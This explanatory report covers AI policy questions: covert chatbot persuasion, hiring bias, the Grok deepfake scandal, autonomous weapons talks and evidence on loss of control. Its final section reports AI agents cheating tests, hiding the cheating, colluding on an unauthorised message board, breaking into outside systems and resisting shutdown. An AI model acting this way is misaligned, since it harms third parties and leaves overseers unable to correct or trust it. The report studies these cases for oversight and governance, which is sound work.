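When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

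All this tells us what happens once someone sits down for a political argument with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

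- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect of the covert campaign could be zero.

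The chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income, even though Velez and colleagues had picked a topic connected to work and money and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 per cent never saw a mention. When the subject came up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

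The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. But even among people who'd had an opening for the subject to come up within the previous day, the covert effect was less than a third the size of the open one. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

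A determined company could go further than this experiment, for example by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. It could also be clumsier. People soon noticed in May 2025 when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Simon expects limited effects on elections for similar reasons. Political views are hard to shift, and even a strong argument has to compete for attention. The field experiment supports this view for covert persuasion in chatbots, but is less reassuring about a future in which people regularly ask chatbots how to vote. People rarely do so now. Anthropic found that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

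Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time. A national regulator could do this with any chatbot available in its country, wherever the developer is based. Private instructions aimed at particular users would be harder to find.

### How bias gets in

In the test of voting information, every chatbot did worse in Spanish than in English. Only 55 per cent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 per cent of the English ones. This is a simple case of algorithmic bias, in which a system serves one group worse than another without a good reason.

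Bias often comes from the training data. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". The company abandoned it.

Bias can also enter through the labels, which tell a system what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a bank trains a hiring tool on managers' ratings of past employees. If the managers rated women lower for the same work, the tool will learn to repeat their prejudice, even if half the employees in the data were women.

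A third source is the choice of what a system predicts. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The selection would have been unfair even if the cost predictions had been perfectly accurate. The researchers calculated that correcting the underestimate would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

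High average accuracy can hide such failures. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall. Their error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. One of the companies was Chinese, so publicity from an American university improved a foreign product without any agreement between governments.

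An AI tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group is suitable for the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and accepted | 40 | 32 |
| Suitable but rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Unsuitable but accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Unsuitable and rejected | 40 | 48 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

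The tool is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups, but it rejects 36 per cent of the suitable applicants in group B and only 20 per cent of those in group A. Half of its mistakes in group A hurt the applicant and half help, whereas 18 of its 20 mistakes in group B hurt the applicant.

An employer could adjust the tool until these error rates match, but that may create a different inequality. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 60 are suitable in A and 30 in B. In both groups, the tool rejects 20 per cent of the suitable applicants and accepts 20 per cent of the unsuitable ones. It then accepts 56 people from A, of whom 48 are suitable (86 per cent), and 38 from B, of whom 24 are suitable (63 per cent). An employer who sees these results may distrust the tool's choices from group B. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable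 unless the groups have the same share of suitable people or the predictions are perfect.

Lawmakers therefore have to decide which inequality matters most, and reasonable governments can choose differently. A single global test of fairness would require them all to make the same choice.

### Language models as recruiters

Audits of language models in hiring have found bias in more than one direction. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similar men and gave lower scores to Black men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

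In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) made the task more like real recruitment by adding company descriptions and telling the models to be selective. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed here. Both studies used older models than those on sale now, and neither followed real applicants, so they don't show how many people have missed out on a job this way. They suggest that employers should test a tool in the setting where they will use it.

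Human reviewers may not correct an AI's bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. This is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight, including the EU's postponed rules on hiring tools.

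National law can nonetheless deal with most biased hiring, because the employer, the applicant and the court are usually in the same country.

### Grok and the border problem

In late December 2025, Grok users discovered that they could upload a photograph of a real person and tell the chatbot to undress that person. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Grok generated thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, some of them of minors. Many appeared publicly on X, the social network that Musk also controls.

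| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Demanded a report on compliance |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | X and xAI | Announced limits on editing images of real people, with blocks in places where such images are illegal |
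| 16 January | California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| 3 February | French prosecutors | Raided X's offices in Paris |

Brazil's prosecutors also gave X five days to stop the images, and American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. The first official demands came within about a week and the first bans after about two weeks. The company announced its main restrictions a few days later.

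Even with those restrictions, Grok could continue to make sexualised deepfakes for users in some jurisdictions, according to Just Security. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still obtained sexualised images, even when they told it that the subject had not consented. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

The block also depended on the location of the user, not of the person pictured. If a user in a country without a suitable law uploads a photograph of a woman in Britain, the resulting image harms her in Britain, but blocking British users doesn't stop it from being made. British regulators can order X to remove the image from its British service, but they have much less power over the user or over copies on foreign websites.

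### Was it an easy case?

Just Security argues that Grok was an easy case and the world still failed to handle it. Sexual images of children are not protected speech anywhere, so governments faced no difficult question about free expression. The article attributes the failure to a lack of "infrastructure" for a joint response, not a lack of political will.

Images of children were an easy case, but images of adults were harder because countries prohibit different things. Some make nude deepfakes a crime, while a picture that puts a real person in a bikini may be degrading but legal. The company's promise to block images where they were illegal makes sense only because so much of the material was degrading but legal.

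The United States could have stopped Grok without international coordination, because xAI is an American company and an American court or regulator could have ordered it to change the product everywhere. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 had already made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. But its requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint did not apply until May 2026. The scandal therefore exposed a gap in American enforcement as well as a gap between countries.

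The response partly succeeded, since pressure from separate governments led to changes in Grok within about three weeks, without a treaty. That is fast for regulators but far too slow for the people in the pictures, because a tool can make thousands of images an hour.

Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes share data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. This would have made little difference in the Grok case, because the images were public and every government already knew about them. It also proposes that governments agree on a minimum response that each must make under its own law when another country reports a serious harm. This fits the case better, because if the United States had accepted such a duty, a complaint from Indonesia or Britain could have led to US action against xAI.

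### Which harms need international rules?

Biased hiring, wrong answers about voting, and campaign ads that domestic parties pay for mostly need better national law or better enforcement of it. Bode and Groome note that the United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections. A treaty would not give such a law the votes it needs in Congress.

Foreign influence operations do cross borders, but a new rule may achieve little against them. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and try to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. A government that runs such an operation is unlikely to obey a treaty against it. It helped that OpenAI could see the accounts and published its findings. Governments could make such warnings routine, although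 these would not cover operatives who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

International rules would help most with sexual images made without consent, because the maker, the company and the victim may each be in a different country. Police can already send urgent requests through a network set up under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but only if their state has joined the convention. Governments could start with images of children, where they already agree on the offence, and require companies to block these images for every user. To extend the rule to images of adults, governments would have to agree on what counts as a sexualised image, which Indonesia and California, for example, would probably define differently.

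## Why is there no treaty on military AI?

National laws protect people even less from a foreign army than from a foreign chatbot company. The main protection in war is international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight. No treaty adds specific rules for AI, although governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. In October 2026, 163 countries voted to move on to negotiations. About three weeks later, a conference in Geneva, where any of 128 states could block a decision, agreed only to two more years of expert talks.

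### Four military uses of AI

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Somebody switches it on, but may not know exactly who or what it will hit. For decades, warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles in this way. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack alone after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot has usually picked the target by then, so whether such a drone counts as autonomous depends on the definition. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, says autonomous weapons are already a reality.

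Armed forces also use AI in ways that leave the final decision to a person. Some systems suggest targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes took about 20 seconds to approve a strike. The Israeli military said that Lavender was only a database and that analysts checked each target independently. Other systems analyse intelligence, for example by sorting satellite images. AI could also support nuclear command by helping detect a missile launch or advising leaders on a response. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement, not a treaty.

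The Geneva talks cover autonomous weapons and largely leave out the other three uses. A system like Lavender therefore stays outside the main debate as long as a person signs off on the target, even if that person has no time to check it.

Military AI is a near-term risk because armies already use it, but it also raises the question of human control that dominates discussion of long-term risks. People who worry about advanced AI fear a system that acts against its operators' intentions, whereas an autonomous weapon can work exactly as its operators intended and still kill someone whom no human chose. Some campaigners work on both problems, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and also wants a treaty on AI weapons. In a poll it commissioned, 94 per cent of British respondents supported such a treaty, as Løvold (2026)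 reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

### Thirteen years of talks

The talks began in the UN Human Rights Council and moved in 2013 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to a Red Cross Red Crescent Conference (2022) report. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose members add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a protocol before anyone has drafted it. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

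A formal group of governmental experts has met since 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options delegations proposed to it, from a binding treaty to no new measures. At the 2021 review conference, opponents blocked a proposal to start negotiations.

In 2023, members postponed the argument over whether an instrument would be binding. They told the experts to draft its content first, as "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows that the number of countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

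The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out alone. They should also be able to deactivate it in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Because most of these measures used the word "should", even a binding treaty with this wording would have left states considerable freedom.

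### What the experts agreed on

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines autonomous weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, and covers human control, risk reduction and accountability. Reaching consensus required concessions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting the following week, where Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) makes a similar criticism but still describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

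The agreed wording of the definition leaves much open. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new phrase meant the same, but EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) doubts this. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire. Any of these parts might fall under the looser definition, because it depends on what a system can do. A state might then have to give surveillance equipment the same legal review as a new weapon.

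The chair also had to explain how much of the target selection a human must do. According to a United Nations transcript, a system still counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it selects which ones to attack. The case is different if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves. The distinction is reasonable, but it may be hard to apply when the formation moves or mixes with civilian traffic.

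Turkey would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal duties. Its delegate said that "must" only restated each state's existing obligations, and that references to human control did not require constant direct control. Turkey also opposed using the report as the basis for a binding instrument. A state that reads the text this way can endorse it without changing its behavior.

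### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference ended on 21 November, a day late. It kept Schialer's two-year period but dropped the commitment to a protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Russia had raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough.

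The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". There was some progress, since the experts previously had to write elements of an instrument and now have to write the instrument itself. But the same states can use the same veto in 2028, so opponents of a treaty gave up very little. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had said beforehand that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. Supporters of a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway, probably because the alternative under the consensus rule was no mandate.

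Counts of those supporters depend on how support is defined. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the coalition's figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. In October, 163 countries had voted for negotiations, but the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding.

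### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes give a better idea of how isolated the opponents are. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
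| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support barely changed while the requests became firmer. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States voted in favour under President Biden and against under President Trump, so its opposition to these resolutions is recent, unlike Russia's.

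China did not vote against any of these resolutions. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, it supported developing rules within the CCW, as long as states agreed on them by consensus. But China has been willing to ban only a narrow class of weapons, which hardly any army would want. In a 2018 paper, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started and that could evolve by themselves.

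### Voluntary principles do little better

Governments that dislike treaties could still agree on soft law. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits for this purpose in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

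At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text of 20 voluntary principles, according to Reuters. The United States and China did not sign. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

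The United States told CCW members in Geneva that it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, but nine months earlier it had declined to sign voluntary norms in A Coruña. That refusal makes its stated preference harder to take at face value. It may have objected to the particular text or to the forum, since it had launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, which dozens of countries joined. Even so, making an agreement non-binding is evidently not enough to win American support.

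### How civilian laws leave out armed forces

Some of the most important AI rules exclude military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe convention leaves out national defence. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, as does the Russian draft that a UN committee approved in November 2026.

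There are sensible reasons for exempting military AI. Few governments would have accepted the AI Act if it had let officials in Brussels inspect their weapons. But the texts that exempt military AI leave it to other bodies, and the main one, the CCW, has produced no law on it. If a company sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital and an army, it must follow the AI Act for the hospital, while the army's use may be exempt. Any specific limits on the army's use then have to come from national policy or the company's contract.

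### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over such a contract began in the United States. American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Defense Department directive, last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

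In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military already used, wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use but would not let a supplier restrict lawful operations.

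When Anthropic refused to give way in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of military contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Human responsibility is a looser condition than Anthropic's, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

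The dispute began before NSPM-11, President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, and continued after it. The government had made two designations under different laws, and courts have reached opposite results on them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

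These rulings concern the government's power over its suppliers. They do not settle when an autonomous weapon is lawful, so they leave open what "any lawful use" permits. If the United States joined a treaty banning some of these weapons, the same contract terms would exclude them. Without such a ban, a company that wants a limit has to negotiate one, and the government can punish the company or buy from a competitor.

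### Is existing law enough?

Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish between military targets and civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. Russia argues that these rules apply fully to weapons that use AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for more. It also says autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and a gun defending a ship may have to fire faster than a person can react.

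The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC want a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot predict, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, duration, area and scale. The proposal would leave many autonomous weapons legal, so "a ban on killer robots" is a misleading name for it.

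The argument about unpredictable weapons follows from humanitarian law, which puts its duties on people, so a commander has to judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. If a weapon searches a wide area for hours, the commander must make that judgement without knowing where or when it will strike, or who will be nearby. Opponents of a treaty can reply that using the weapon in such conditions would already be illegal. They are probably right in many cases, but each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and may decide for itself what is legal. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". An agreed limit, for example on how long a weapon may search, would be much easier to apply than a general duty to be careful.

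Assigning responsibility is also difficult. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian commits a war crime, but when a weapon misidentifies and kills a civilian, nobody may have intended the killing or known it would happen. The state remains responsible under international law, but prosecutors may have no individual to charge. Russia's argument does not resolve this, and a treaty would do so only if it specified who must supervise the weapon and what they must know about it.

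The case against autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on dignity. An ICRC expert said they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Those who reject it can ask why death from an autonomous drone is less dignified than death from an artillery shell fired by someone who never saw the victim. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle that disagreement, and armies rarely publish such evidence.

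The case for new rules is stronger for unpredictable weapons than for anti-personnel ones. Existing law on unpredictable weapons has a clear aim but gives commanders little guidance, while states disagree about what the law on anti-personnel weapons should aim to do.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. The United States and China had both worked on such weapons, and both later joined the ban. The ban's narrow scope helped, because armies could keep their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomy is far more useful to armies than blinding lasers, because it lets a drone keep working when an enemy jams its signals and lets one person control many drones at once.

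The treaty banning landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons in that the victim sets them off, was negotiated outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW, which decides by consensus, agreed only to restrict them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a full ban, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The treaty still worked for most of the world. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and casualties fell sharply in its first 15 years.

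Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this, in a separate conference or through the General Assembly, where they have enough votes. A ban would not bind the United States or Russia, but it might make their allies unwilling to use or host the weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, which suggests it takes the possibility seriously.

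A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than the ban on landmines. Inspectors can count mines and watch a state destroy them, but a software update may turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing its appearance. The landmine ban is also losing members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left by February 2026, because they feared a Russian attack and did not want to go without a weapon that Russia still used. They would probably be just as reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

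## What is the evidence that people could lose control of AI systems?

For years, the argument that people could lose control of AI systems rested on theory and laboratory experiments. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents support some steps of the argument, but the last steps, from a break-in to a catastrophe, are still forecasts.

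### The argument in four steps

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by running programs or using the web. They can cause serious trouble on their own only if they can work towards a goal for a long time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That figure soon went out of date, given the doubling rate that the UN's scientific panel reported, and in July OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that lasted several days. Bengio and colleagues think progress could slow, continue or speed up dramatically before 2030.

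An agent's goals may also differ from what its developers intended, which researchers call misalignment. Developers reward an AI system for good results in training, but the system may learn something else. Thorstad (2026) collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent had a faulty reward, for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another had a sound reward and learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests, because the goal it had learned matched the reward only in training. Nobody seriously disputes that such failures happen, but people disagree about how bad they could become.

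Many different goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so agents with different goals might all gather resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and the evidence that AI systems behave this way is mixed. The UN panel's July report found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tried instructions that clearly put the shutdown ahead of the task, and the models complied. That suggests the models had resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. But Palisade later found that some models resisted even when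 explicitly told not to.

Finally, people have to fail to notice or correct the problem. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in the tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving, according to the House of Lords Library. Nobody knows how fast those abilities will advance, or whether AI systems would use them. People could also lose control without any evasion, by handing over more decisions than they can check, which researchers call passive loss of control.

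### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 took part in the attack, an attempt to get the test answers from Hugging Face. These details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), by two staff members at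 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September. The brief describes agents that, between May and July, also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

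The immediate consequences were limited, though Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI's agents also affected others besides Hugging Face. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that one had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and that the main driver was a highly capable research model that it uses only internally. OpenAI had also missed warnings. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, well before the attack became public.

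### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and that others attacked real organisations' systems. Stan stresses that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

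An attack on a target that the instructions describe as simulated is much weaker evidence of a dangerous goal than the attack on Hugging Face. But Anthropic didn't blame only the faulty connection. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, although it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a failure of operational security and two alignment problems as causes, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

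A separate case is harder to explain as an accident. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, again without the usual safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

The break-ins were rare. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three cases, or one in 47,000. The company later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious as the four it already knew about, a rate of one in 120 million. The second figure understates the risk because many of those runs gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. Even very rare behaviour will occur regularly when a company runs its models this often.

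The search also indicates that people are limited in how well they can oversee these systems directly. The fourth break-in happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first filter flagged 9.2 million records, far more than a team of people could read, so the company had Claude review them. Anthropic was using one of its models to check its models. This may be unavoidable, but it is close to what people who worry about passive loss of control describe.

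Most unintended actions are much less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

### Careless testing or misaligned agents?

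Some critics see the Hugging Face attack as evidence about OpenAI more than about AI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. In their view, the UN panel made an ordinary failure of security and oversight look like a technical mystery. They would rely on corporate liability, which gives governments a reason to act without first settling a disputed theory about catastrophe.

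Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this point in legal terms in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if these bodies concentrate on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions, they may end up making the company's defence for it.

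There is good evidence of carelessness. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

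The critics also object to describing agents as if they had human motives. In its brief, the panel states that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that agents' messages are only plausible text, given their training and the situation, and do not reveal intentions. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) quotes a similar complaint from consciousness researcher Anil Seth about a viral summary that described "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. But Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing needed to improve massively.

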